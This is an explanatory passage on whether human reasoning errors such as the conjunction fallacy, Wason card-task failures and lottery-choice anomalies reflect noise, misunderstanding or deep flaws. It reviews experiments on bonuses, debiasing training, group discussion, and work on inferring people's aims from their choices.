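Suppose that the true probabilities of cloudy and cold weather are as follows, and that d is again 0.1.

| Weather | True probability | Average estimate |
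|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Cold | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Cloudy and cold | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Cloudy or cold | 0.70 | 0.66 |

All four estimates are wrong, yet 0.58 + 0.34 − 0.26 − 0.66 = 0. Each estimate contains one extra d, and these cancel because the sum adds two estimates and subtracts two. This leaves the true sum, which is zero, multiplied by (1 − 2d).

Costello and Watts used data from 83 people who had estimated the chances of 12 pairs of weather conditions in Ireland. Participants broke the conjunction rule in 49% of cases, but the sum P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B), which should equal zero, averaged only 0.66 on a 100-point scale. It was no further from zero for people who committed many fallacies than for those who committed few. About half the participants had answered in probabilities and the rest in days out of 100. The error rate was similar for both wordings, so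 asking for frequencies doesn't help with every problem.

A second experiment, with 66 students, gave weaker support than its headline figure suggests. The sum averaged −3.90, and another sum that should also equal zero averaged 3.82. Pooling them gives −0.01, but only because the two misses are in opposite directions. With 594 values for each sum, chance alone would normally produce a miss of about one point. (This is a rough figure, because each student supplied nine of the values.)

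The same experiment produced better evidence for the model. The model predicts that if you add a student's estimates for "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy", then subtract the estimate for "cold", the result should be d, its measure of noise. Costello and Watts used six such sums to estimate how noisy each student's judgments were. The noisier students committed the conjunction fallacy more often (a correlation of 0.57).

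People could also pass the cancelling-sum test without following probability theory. Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues proposed that people judge "A and B" by averaging the probabilities of A and B, with more weight on the lower one, and judge "A or B" the same way but with more weight on the higher one. Suppose the probability of cold is 0.30, the probability of cloudy is 0.60, and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. "Cloudy and cold" then comes out at 0.36 and "cloudy or cold" at 0.54. These add up to 0.90, as do 0.30 and 0.60, so the cancelling sum is zero. Yet the method violates probability theory, because it makes "cloudy and cold" more probable than "cold".

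In *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, Costello and Watts (2016) acknowledge that averaging also predicts a sum of zero. They object that averaging, even with random noise added, predicts a fallacy rate of at least 50% for every pair of events with unequal probabilities. But Fisk and Pidgeon (1996) found rates below 10% for some pairs.

### Error rates above one half

The noise model can't produce a conjunction fallacy rate above 50%, because its average estimate for "A and B" is never higher than its average estimate for A, and random deviations are as likely to go up as down. In 2012 Costello and Watts attributed rates of 80% or more to confusing wording, and by 2016 they had also changed the model.

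The change lets people misread combined events more often than single ones. Deciding whether a remembered woman was a feminist bank teller takes two judgements, and either can go wrong. If d is 0.1 for bank tellers and 0.15 for feminist bank tellers, the average estimates in the Linda example become 14 and about 18 in 100. The combined event now looks more probable on average, so more than half of people should commit the fallacy. This happens only for combinations with a true probability below 0.5. The change also means the cancelling sum should be close to zero, but no longer exactly zero.

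Zhao, Shah and Osherson found some independent evidence for the extra noise. They showed people sets of coloured shapes and asked for the probability that a random item would have a single feature, such as being red, or a combination, such as being a red square. The average estimates missed the true figures by about 0.03 for single features and 0.08 for combinations, and estimates for combinations tended to vary more from person to person.

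Costello and Watts then simulated Fisk and Pidgeon's study, which used ten scenarios including Linda. The simulated fallacy rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones, but for the problem with the highest real rate, 83.9%, the model predicted only 65.7%. Participants in that problem gave the two separate statements average probabilities of 84% and 21%, and gave the combination 42%. The simulation gave the combination 22%. For noise to produce 42%, with everything else in the simulation unchanged, people would have to misread about 38% of their memories of the combination, whereas the simulation assumed 6.5%. A weighted average of the two separate probabilities, with two-thirds of the weight on the lower one, gives exactly 42%. This is only one problem out of many, and averaging does badly on others, but the noise model clearly leaves something out here.

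Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, also doubt that noise explains the fallacy. They think an important factor is inductive confirmation, or how far evidence raises the probability of a claim. Linda's student politics make it much more likely that she is a feminist, and people may report this increase instead of the probability itself. The evidence on this proposal is mixed. Crupi and Tentori also point out that, even if Costello and Watts are right about the cause, someone whose estimates are wrong in a predictable direction has biased judgements, however sound the method behind them.

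### Hedging from a small sample

The pull towards the middle could also come from sensible caution. In Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, people estimate a probability by recalling or imagining a few cases, then adjust the result because the sample is small. The example is a fairground game in which players throw balls at coconuts. Someone who has seen one throw, which hit a coconut, shouldn't conclude that every throw will hit. In the model, the person adds a small number β to the count of hits and to the count of misses before working out the proportion:

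estimate = (hits + β) / (throws + 2β)

With β equal to 1, one hit in one throw gives an estimate of 2/3 instead of 1. Such estimates are usually more accurate for small samples but are inconsistent with each other, so on this account people give up some coherence to gain accuracy. Suppose the throw also knocked the coconut off its stand. The estimate is 2/3 for "hits and knocks it off" and 1/3 for "hits and doesn't knock it off". These add up to 1, but they should add up to the estimate for "hits", which is 2/3.

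The Bayesian sampler's averages match those of the noise model when d equals β/(N + 2β), where N is the number of cases in the sample. With β at 1 and eight cases, d is 0.1, so a true 0.1 again becomes 0.18 and a true 0.9 becomes 0.82. To allow fallacy rates above 50%, Zhu and colleagues assume that people consider fewer cases when they judge combinations. The models differ in what would reduce the bias. In the Bayesian sampler, a larger sample is enough, and with 98 cases a true 0.1 becomes 0.108. In the noise model, a person who recalled a thousand days would still average 0.18 unless they also misread a smaller share of them.

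The models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. In Costello and Watts's model, people count the days they remember as icy, count how many of those they also remember as frosty, and divide the second count by the first. Misreadings affect both counts. In the Bayesian sampler, people think only of icy days and estimate the chance of frost as they would any other probability.

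Zhu and colleagues compared the noise model with the Bayesian sampler by asking 59 people about weather that tends to go together ("icy" and "frosty", "normal" and "typical"). They calculated eight sums that should average zero in the noise model but not in the Bayesian sampler. Seven of the eight differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicted. The sampler also best fit the average answers of 40 of the 59 participants, and of 52 of 84 participants in another experiment with less closely related weather. When Zhu and colleagues compared the full spread of each person's answers, the sampler did better only if they assumed that people use samples of about 17 cases or fewer. When they allowed larger samples, the models did about equally well in one experiment, and the noise model did better in the other.

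Zhu and colleagues don't claim that these judgements are as rational as possible. Adding the same β for single events and for combinations implies beliefs that contradict each other. A slightly different adjustment would remove the contradiction and be just as easy to calculate, but it doesn't fit people's answers. The models also don't easily explain answers to the original Linda problem, where people compare two statements directly. Someone who judged both statements from the same set of imagined women could not count more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that people draw a new sample for each statement, and a smaller one when they only have to choose the more likely statement.

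### Noise in choices between gambles

Noise can distort studies of choices as well as estimates. Economists often infer how much people dislike risk from their choices between lotteries. Suppose a woman cares only about expected value, the average payout over many plays, and can take either $10 for certain or a lottery worth $11 on average. If the lottery is simple, she chooses it 95% of the time. If it is complicated, she makes more mistakes and chooses it only 65% of the time, so an economist might conclude that it was too risky for her. If the lottery were worth only $9, the same mistakes would lead her to choose the complicated version 35% of the time and the simple one 5% of the time, and she would seem to enjoy risk.

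An observer normally can't tell a mistake from an unusual taste, so Enke and Shubatt (2023), in *Quantifying Lottery Choice Complexity*, first gave people a task with a known right answer. Participants earned a bonus only if they picked the lottery with the higher expected value. Enke and Shubatt then used the errors on 2,220 such problems to work out what makes a choice hard.

The most important feature was how much the two lotteries' payouts differ beyond their difference in expected value. Choosing between $9 for certain and a coin toss for $10 or $20 is easy, because the toss pays more whichever way it lands. Choosing between $10 for certain and a coin toss for nothing or $22 is harder. The toss is worth $1 more on average, but it pays either $10 less or $12 more than the certain option, and the chooser has to weigh these against each other.

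Enke and Shubatt turned these features into an index of complexity and applied it to about one million ordinary choices across 11,000 problems. People were 35 to 39 percentage points more likely to pick the lottery with the lower expected value in the most complex problems than in the least complex. They were also more likely, by a similar margin, to choose differently when they saw the same problem again. Letting noise vary with complexity improved the fit of a standard model of choice by 14%, more than adding all the parts of prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people overweight losses and distort probabilities.

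The method assumes that whatever makes expected values hard to compare also makes it hard for people to tell which lottery they prefer. Enke and Shubatt offer some support for this, since people also felt less sure of their ordinary choices when the index was high. They claim only that noise can be strong enough to hide a dislike of small risks or look like one, not that nobody has such a dislike.

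### Which effects survive

People still commit the conjunction fallacy when the wording is clearer, but often at rates of 50% or lower. A rate in that range can't show whether people used a bad rule or a good method with a noisy memory.

Asking the same people twice can help distinguish a reasoning error from random noise. If someone's answers scatter around values that obey the conjunction rule, the average of two answers should break the rule less often than a single answer. Costello and Watts report that when Nilsson and colleagues tried this, the averages broke it more often. Rounding may explain part of the result. A person who gives 20% for both a combination and one of its parts has obeyed the rule, and averaging makes such ties rarer. Extra noise in estimates for combinations would also produce the result, because people's average estimates would then break the rule too.

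Neither misunderstanding nor random noise easily explains why 65% of Tversky and Kahneman's students found the argument from resemblance more convincing than the argument that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They had both arguments in front of them, so they didn't need to recall any bank tellers, and the correct argument spelled out the intended reading. This result is much better evidence of a deep flaw than the finding that 85% ranked the statements wrongly, though it comes from only 58 people.

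Noise can't explain the errors in Wason's card task either. Of 128 students, 59 chose the two cards that the rule mentions. If all the students had chosen at random, only about eight would have made that selection, because there are 16 possible selections from four cards, counting the choice of none. The 59 may still have understood "if" or "every" differently from Wason.

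## Testing whether errors yield to money, teaching and discussion

Some errors remain after researchers have clarified the wording and allowed for noise. Researchers can judge how deep these errors go by offering people money, teaching or discussion and seeing whether they improve. A bonus makes people try harder, so it should correct slips of attention, but it gives them no information about what they are doing wrong. Teaching can replace a bad shortcut with a better method. Discussion tests the standards people reason by, because they have to recognise that the right argument is better than their own when they hear it.

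### Money

Economists have often suspected that people do badly on psychologists' puzzles because they gain nothing by answering correctly. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where the researchers could afford bonuses worth more than a month's income.

Each student first answered two questions with no bonus. They then answered two on a different topic, with a bonus if their answer to a randomly chosen one was right. The bonus was 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) in some sessions and 13,000 (about $130) in others, slightly more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000. Sessions were randomly assigned the small or large bonus, so the two can be compared fairly. The questions without a bonus always came first, so practice or tiredness could distort comparisons between them and the bonus questions.

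The topics included Wason's card task, in an abstract version and a version about the legal drinking age, and the cognitive reflection test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In one question, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, the bat costs 100 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many say 10 shillings, but the correct answer is 5, because if the ball cost 10, the bat would cost 110 and the pair 120.

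Other students worked on problems about base rates, or how common something is. In one problem, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. The question is how likely a woman with a positive result is to have cancer. Out of 1,000 women, about 8 of the 10 with cancer test positive, but so do about 95 of the 990 without it, so the answer is 8 out of 103, or 7.8%. People usually give a much higher figure because they neglect how rare the disease is. Each student saw one problem stated in percentages and another stated as counts of people, with a diagram.

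These are the approximate shares of correct answers:

| Problem | No bonus | Small bonus | Large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, in percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, in counts | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Card task, abstract | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Card task, drinking age | 53% | 59% | 62% |

The last topic was anchoring, in which people's estimates shift towards an irrelevant number. Students used their phone number and year of birth to generate a number close to either 20 or 80. They then said whether light takes more or fewer minutes than this number to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, and estimated the exact time. Each extra point in the irrelevant number raised their estimates by about half a minute, whatever the bonus.

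The students offered the large bonus tried harder, spending 39% longer on each question than those offered the small one, but they clearly did better only on the cognitive reflection test. For the abstract card task and the base-rate problems stated in percentages, Enke and colleagues can rule out a gain of more than 3 or 4 percentage points. Gains of up to 14 points on the drinking-age version of the card task and 18 points on the base-rate problems stated in counts remain possible, so money may help somewhat when a problem is easier to picture.

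Before seeing the results, 68 researchers and students of experimental economics predicted that the small bonus would improve performance by about 25% and the large one by another 25%.

Many students seem not to have known that they needed a better method. They rated their confidence in their answers to the card tasks at an average of 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, and a larger bonus hardly changed this. Someone already sure of an answer has little reason to look for another, however much is at stake. Spending an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about one more correct answer in every hundred.

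Enke and colleagues conclude that these biases come from cognitive limitations rather than low effort. The evidence against low effort is strong for the abstract problems. But the limitation could be fixed in the brain, or these students may never have been taught the right method, and we can't tell which by offering a bonus.

### Teaching

Early attempts to train people out of their biases mostly failed, or worked only on problems like the ones in the lesson. Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, had more success with a detective game that takes about an hour. Players make decisions in situations designed to bring out three biases. After each level, the game explains the biases, shows players how biased their decisions were and gives them practice problems. Other participants watched a 30-minute video about the same biases.

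One experiment covered confirmation bias (looking mainly for evidence that supports what one already believes), the habit of explaining behaviour by character instead of circumstances, and people's belief that they are less biased than others. A second experiment, with a different game and video, covered anchoring, representativeness and the assumption that other people think as we do. Participants took a different version of the test each time.

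| Training | Fall in bias straight afterwards | Fall in bias at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 46% | 35% after 2 months |
| First video | 19% | 20% after 2 months |
| Second game | 32% | 24% after 3 months |
| Second video | 26% | 19% after 3 months |

The second game taught the conjunction rule, and the tests of representativeness included the conjunction fallacy. Three months later, players' scores on representativeness were still better than before the game by about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary from person to person. An improvement like this from an hour's game is hard to explain if untrained people break the rule because of a fixed limit.

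The main weakness of both experiments is that they had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests repeatedly. We can be more confident that the first game worked better than the first video, because the researchers randomly assigned participants to play or watch.

Studies with an untrained group find smaller effects. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025) covers 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants. On average, training reduced bias by 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student ahead of about 60% of untrained students. Every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias in its methods, so even this figure may be too high. The lead author told EducationHQ that overconfidence was relatively easy to reduce. Representativeness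 seemed hard to overcome, which conflicts with the results for the detective game. The game gave people more practice and personal feedback than an ordinary lesson would, but the study of it had no untrained group, which might have revealed a smaller effect.

A whole course may do more than an hour's training. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) compared 113 students in a semester-long critical thinking class with 284 students in other philosophy classes. The critical thinking class taught five rules, including one to ignore sunk costs, which are money, time or effort already spent that can't be recovered. Students rated how strong a reason certain facts gave for accepting a conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). In the sunk-cost problem, where the right answer was 1, the trained students' average fell from 5.37 to 1.41,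 while the other students' average barely changed, from 5.53 to 5.55.

The trained students also became much better at noticing when a correlation doesn't show a cause, when an extreme result is likely to be followed by a more ordinary one, and when a plan ignores better alternatives. Their ratings of two reasonable arguments barely changed, so they had not simply learned to distrust every argument. Their answers on the gambler's fallacy didn't improve, but both groups had done well on that question from the start.

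After 16 months, the trained students still did better on new questions. Their average on sunk costs was 1.86, compared with 4.17 for the others (lower is better). Their average on correlation and cause had gone back up from 2.32 to 3.39, though the new question may have been harder. Only 28 trained students took part in the follow-up. Students had also chosen their own classes, each rule had only one question per test, and one of the researchers taught the class.

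The teacher introduced each rule with an easy case, such as someone who opens one of three envelopes, finds $5 and takes it without looking in the other two. Students readily saw the mistake and accepted the rule, then spent the rest of the semester learning to spot harder cases. Bishop and colleagues report that, in teaching thousands of students, they have never had one publicly reject a rule at the first stage. Students may be reluctant to argue with the person who grades them. Still, the flaw looks much more like a failure to apply a good standard than a faulty standard.

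### From the classroom to a decision

Training is of little use if people apply it only when they know they are taking a test about bias. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) gave the first detective game to business students in Paris. In one of their ordinary courses, the students also had to decide whether a motor-racing team should compete on a cold day. Nobody told them the game and the decision were connected.

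The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. One graph showed the temperatures at which the team's engines had failed, and suggested no clear pattern. Another showed the races without a failure. Students had to compare the two to see that an engine was almost certain to fail in the cold. Those who wanted to race could easily stop after the first graph.

Of the 108 students who had not yet trained, 72% chose to race, compared with 59% of the 182 who had. Sellier and colleagues describe trained students as 29% less likely to make the wrong choice, but these rates give a reduction of about 19%. Trained students listed fewer reasons for racing, but not significantly more against it.

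Students had picked their own training dates, so the more careful ones may have trained earlier. Sellier and colleagues checked this by looking only at the 94 students who trained within three days of the case, before or after. In that group, 48% of the trained students and 73% of the untrained ones chose to race. This makes it less likely that the difference arose because more careful students signed up early. But the decision was hypothetical, and most of the trained students in the full sample still answered wrongly.

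### Discussion

In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the card task to 32 students working alone and to 20 groups of five or six. Only 9% of the individuals chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the groups.

A group could do better because it is more likely to include someone who can solve the task. If each member had a 9% chance of solving it alone, the chance that at least one would is 38% in a group of five (1 − 0.91⁵) and 43% in a group of six. Even if that person always persuaded the rest, the groups should have succeeded only about four times in ten. The samples are small, but the groups' higher success rate suggests that some worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

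Confident people might also talk others into an answer, right or wrong. Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Hugo Mercier tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014), using other puzzles with provable answers. In one, a married man is looking at a woman, who is looking at an unmarried man. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If the woman is married, she is looking at an unmarried man, and if she isn't, a married man is looking at her. Most people say we can't tell, because we don't know whether she is married.

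When participants read an argument against their own answer, with no sign of how confident its author was, many switched to the right answer and hardly any switched to a wrong one. In other experiments, many people who had discussed the puzzles in groups then solved new ones by themselves, so the groups did not succeed only by pooling their members' memories.

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber had proposed an explanation in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011). They argued that reasoning evolved mainly to help people persuade others and judge what others tell them. A person who wants to persuade gains little by looking for reasons to doubt their own view, so people reasoning alone tend to settle for weak arguments that support their first idea. They are more demanding when someone else is trying to convince them. In a group that disagrees, each person's bias matters less because the others look for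 faults in that person's arguments.

The theory fits the card task well, but there is evidence against its claim that people judge others' arguments well. In the Linda problem, most of Tversky and Kahneman's students found the argument from resemblance more convincing than the correct one. They read both arguments and didn't have to defend either, so laziness in making their own case can't explain the choice. Mercier and Sperber could reply that reading two sentences differs from a discussion, in which people can question and press each other. That may be true, but the same reply would apply to the participants who read an argument and changed their minds.

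Group discussion also depends on disagreement. If everyone starts with the same wrong answer and finds it obvious, nobody has a reason to argue.

### Whether errors have a common source

If many errors came from one fault, people who made one error would tend to make the others, and a single remedy might correct them all. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West looked for such patterns by comparing people's biases with their cognitive ability, which they usually measured by scores on American college entrance tests.

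*On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (2008) found that many classic biases, including anchoring, sunk costs and the conjunction effect, had little or no relation to cognitive ability. In many of these experiments each person saw only one version of a problem, so nothing prompted them to notice an inconsistency. More able people did do better on some other tasks. In Wason's card selection task, for instance, they were less likely to choose just the cards that the rule mentions.

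In their explanation, avoiding an error requires knowing the relevant rule, noticing that it applies, and being able to hold back the tempting answer while working out the right one. Ability helps most with the last of these, and it doesn't help people who never notice that there is a problem. This fits the finding that neither grades nor scores on the cognitive reflection test predicted the business students' racing decision. However, many of the students had top marks on that test, so it could not separate them well.

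Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak later built a broader test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which they described in *The Rationality Quotient* in 2016. Its 20 parts cover both skills, such as probabilistic reasoning, and unhelpful beliefs, such as superstition. Total scores are substantially related to cognitive ability, but two people with the same total may make quite different errors.

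Low correlations between biases may also mean that the tests are unreliable. Random variation in scores weakens any correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Suppose that ability and resistance to bias have a true correlation of 0.5, and that the ability test has a reliability of 0.9. If the bias test has a reliability of only 0.21, the figure for Bruckmaier and colleagues' mixed set of puzzles, the observed correlation will be about 0.22. A researcher could easily conclude that the two are barely related. (Reliability that low may also mean that the puzzles don't measure a single trait, in which case there is no one true correlation to find.)

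Reliability varies widely between biases. In the detective-game experiments, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.62 for anchoring and from 0.86 to 0.93 for representativeness. Morewedge and colleagues selected questions whose results agreed with each other, so the higher figures show that a single bias can be measured consistently, but not whether different biases share a cause. Bishop and colleagues asked only one question per bias, which gives no way to estimate reliability.

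The results from the other philosophy classes are better evidence against a single source of error. Students in those classes spent a semester studying arguments and improved on none of the five rules, while students who learned the rules improved on four. People seem to need to learn the particular rule and practise recognising where it applies. None of these comparisons would reveal an error that everyone makes, because correlations depend on differences between people.

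### Which errors look shallow

People can easily be taught to ignore sunk costs, and the lesson seems to last, so honouring sunk costs looks like a shortcut they can replace. Mistaking a correlation for a cause is probably another, though the effect of teaching may fade. Some errors on the cognitive reflection test are even shallower, since people correct them for a large enough bonus, but about half of the answers were still wrong when a month's income was at stake.

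On the card task, most individuals fail even when they try hard, yet most groups succeed without teaching. This is hard to reconcile with people having faulty standards of reasoning, because group members have to recognise the right argument when they hear it. The evidence from the Linda problem is less clear. Training improved people's scores on related problems, but most of the lessons in the randomised trials did little to reduce reliance on representativeness, and many students preferred the wrong argument. Money did not reduce anchoring, and the detective game reduced it by only about two-thirds of a standard deviation.

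An error that persists may still be shallow, because researchers may not have tried the right kind of help. In Nairobi, the large bonus did not improve students' answers to base-rate problems stated in percentages, but across all the bonus levels students gave more than twice as many correct answers when the problems used counts and a diagram (26% compared with 11%). Anyone who had tried only money might have concluded that these students could not solve such problems. Similarly, practice with the cards helped few of Wason and Shapiro's students, but groups later did well.

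To show that a limit is fixed, researchers need to say what the limit is and predict where it will take effect. They can do this for deeply nested sentences, where the limit is short-term memory and listeners should understand more if they can write the sentence down. Nobody has an equally good account of why people working alone choose the wrong cards in the Wason selection task.

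## Telling a mistake from an unusual aim

A student in Nairobi who could win a month's income by correctly working out the price of a ball gave the wrong answer. The student's aim was clear, but most decisions outside the laboratory are harder to judge. A man who buys a lottery ticket every week may overestimate his chances, or he may know the odds and enjoy looking forward to the draw. To tell which, an observer has to know what he wants, and people's aims are usually inferred from their choices.

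Economists often avoid this circle by assuming that people choose what is best for them, so that their choices reveal their preferences. On that assumption nobody makes mistakes, so it can't help us measure how irrational anyone is.

### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, put the problem into mathematics. A person's policy, π, is a complete list of what they do in every situation. Their reward, R, gives each possible action in each situation a score from −1 to 1, depending on how well it serves their aims. The planner, p, is whatever turns those aims into actions, including all the person's skills and biases. The three are related by a short equation:

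p(R) = π

An observer sees only π and wants to work out p and R. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to say what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann consider the easiest case for the observer, who knows the whole policy and can predict everything the person will ever do.

Their Theorem 1 shows that even this observer can't rule out any aims. For any policy and any reward, however badly they seem to match, one can define a planner that produces that policy whatever reward it receives. It therefore produces the policy when given the chosen reward, so the person's behaviour can't rule that reward out. The theorem also shows that any planner that can produce the policy does so for some reward, because that is what "can produce" means. Behaviour therefore rules out only those planners that could never have produced it.

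Three extreme accounts fit any behaviour. Suppose a lottery player buys a $2 ticket every Friday, and each ticket pays back $1 on average.

| Reading | Score for buying | Score for keeping the $2 | How he chooses | Is buying a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He has no aims | 0 | 0 | Buys, whatever the scores | No, because nothing matters to him |
| He pursues his aims perfectly | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score | No |
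| He opposes his own aims perfectly | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score | Yes, every week |

All three accounts predict a ticket every Friday. If he skips the week when his rent is due, each can cover that too, with different scores or a different fixed action for that week. More observation doesn't help, because evidence changes the odds between two accounts only if one of them made it more likely than the other:

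odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the behaviour on account 1 ÷ chance of it on account 2)

Here both chances are 1, so the odds don't change. Asking him doesn't help either, because his answer is also an action. If he perfectly opposes his own aims, he would act against them by telling us that he loves the draw.

Nobody would believe that he has no aims or opposes them all, but more realistic accounts have the same problem. If he cares only about money, buying a $2 ticket makes sense to him only if he thinks the average payout is more than $2. If he knows it is $1, he must get more than $1 worth of fun from the ticket. Or he might believe it pays $1.60 and get 50 cents' worth of fun. His purchases show only that the payout he expects and the fun he gets add up to more than $2. A friend who talks him out of buying helps him if he misjudges the odds, but deprives him of a cheap pleasure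 if he doesn't.

This problem is smaller for the classic reasoning puzzles, because people are told what to aim for. Even so, most people who took the employer's side in the card task about days off seem to have had an aim of their own. The problem is much larger for choices about money, risk and health, where people can reasonably want different things.

### Why the simplest account does not win

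Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle seems like it should rule out the extreme accounts. A reward that lists everything a man does and gives each item one point looks more complicated than "he wants money and overrates long shots."

Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Suppose a short program describes the lottery player's real aims and biases. Together these determine his policy. A second program can calculate the policy in the same way, keep only the policy, and add an instruction to follow it whatever the aims. That program describes a man with no aims, and it is only slightly longer than the program for the sensible account. Similar additions produce the other two extreme accounts, so none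 of the three can be much more complex than the simplest account that fits.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without claiming to prove it, that the sensible account is longer than these three, because it has to include how much of each choice is bias and how much is taste, in every situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to explain that difference and give the size of the bias for each person. It would also have to settle disputed questions, such as what counts as rational.

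Much depends on this unproven part. In a common version of Occam's razor, each extra binary digit in a program halves the weight given to the account it encodes. If the sensible account were just 20 digits shorter than a rival, it would be favoured by about a million to one.

Occam's razor does even worse at telling a person's aims from their exact opposite. Take the sensible account and reverse every score, so that the man now wants to lose money. Then reverse the planner too, so that it treats every score as its negative. The two changes cancel, and he does exactly what he did before:

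(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The reversed account is longer only by the two minus signs.

The main reservation about the result is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character and every rival is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number take little code. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Still, anyone who picks a language because it makes ordinary human aims short to describe has already assumed what those aims are.

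In everyday life people often agree about who is being foolish. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share "normative assumptions" about what others want and what sensible behaviour looks like, which we can't have learned from observation alone. Most of us, for example, would never consider that the lottery player might be trying to lose. Anyone who wants to tell mistakes from unusual aims has to add some assumption of this kind, and researchers have tried several.

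### Letting people judge their own choices

Researchers can let people judge which of their own choices were mistakes. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) gave participants an incentive to report which general rules they wanted their decisions to follow. The participants then chose between lotteries, and when a choice broke a rule they had endorsed, they could reconsider.

One of the rules was independence. Suppose a woman chooses $23 for certain over an 80% chance of $30, but then chooses a 16% chance of $30 over a 20% chance of $23. The second choice is the first with an added 80% chance that she gets nothing whichever option she picks. Under independence, this addition shouldn't change her preference, but people often switch this way, which economists call the common ratio effect.

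Many participants endorsed the rules and changed their choices to fit them. The Nielsen and Rehbeck appendix reports that 60.0% endorsed all six standard rules. The list also included six control rules, and 64.5% of participants endorsed none of those, so most people weren't approving every rule they saw. But only 39.1% endorsed every standard rule and no control rule.

The method assumes that a person's second thoughts are closer to their real aims than their first. *The Effect of Framing on when Choices are Mistakes*, a conference paper that builds on the same design, applies this assumption by classifying people as having made a mistake if they break a rule and then revise their choice to comply. If the assumption is correct, these errors are fairly shallow, because people already accept the standard and can apply it once someone points out the conflict.

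But people may also revise an answer because an experimenter has shown them that it conflicts with something they said earlier, and they don't want to look inconsistent. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) notes that this kind of study involves some "education" or "preaching", and that some people may break the rules deliberately and think it rational to do so. The woman who took the $23 may have wanted to avoid the regret of gambling away a sure thing. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an older experiment in which Slovic and Tversky argued for one answer to a similar problem, and some participants changed their minds about what was rational, so people's revised answers may partly depend on who argued with them.

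### Taking the risk out of a lottery

People tend to overvalue small chances of winning money and undervalue large ones. They also tend to give up too much to avoid a small chance of losing money and too little to avoid a large one. And they give losses more weight than gains, which economists call loss aversion. Prospect theory describes these patterns and fits the weekly lottery player well, but it doesn't show whether he has a taste for long shots or is bad at working out what they are worth. To separate the two, Ryan Oprea, an economist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, used a task in which there is no doubt about what people should want.

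In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) showed people descriptions of 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, participants received the contents of one box opened at random. In the "mirror" version, they received the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is $22.50 for certain. Participants valued both versions by choosing between the boxes and a series of fixed payments that rose in steps of $1.

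A mirror involves no risk, so a taste for risk can't affect its value. Anyone who values this one at $18 has made a mistake, as long as they prefer more money to less. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the mirror fixes the reward, so any error must come from the planner. Oprea then assumes that if a person makes the same error with mirrors and lotteries, the same planner probably causes it in both cases.

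The experiment had 673 participants across all its versions. They overvalued and undervalued mirrors in the same pattern as lotteries, and about as strongly. They also showed loss aversion. People who made the largest errors on mirrors tended to show the strongest pattern on lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk consists of mistakes people make when something is complicated to value.

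Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and argued that many participants had not understood the task. Simonsohn summarised their case on the research blog Data Colada. Participants answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery before valuing the lotteries and four about its mirror before valuing the mirrors, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of mirrors was correct, while the median valuation of lotteries followed prospect theory. In Oprea's data, 21% of people gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies.

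Simonsohn also explained how careless answers could create the pattern, another case of noise that looks like bias. Someone who picks a value at random between $0 and $25 will say $12.50 on average, which is far too much for a mirror worth $2.50 and far too little for one worth $22.50. Prospect theory predicts the same pattern for lotteries with the same boxes.

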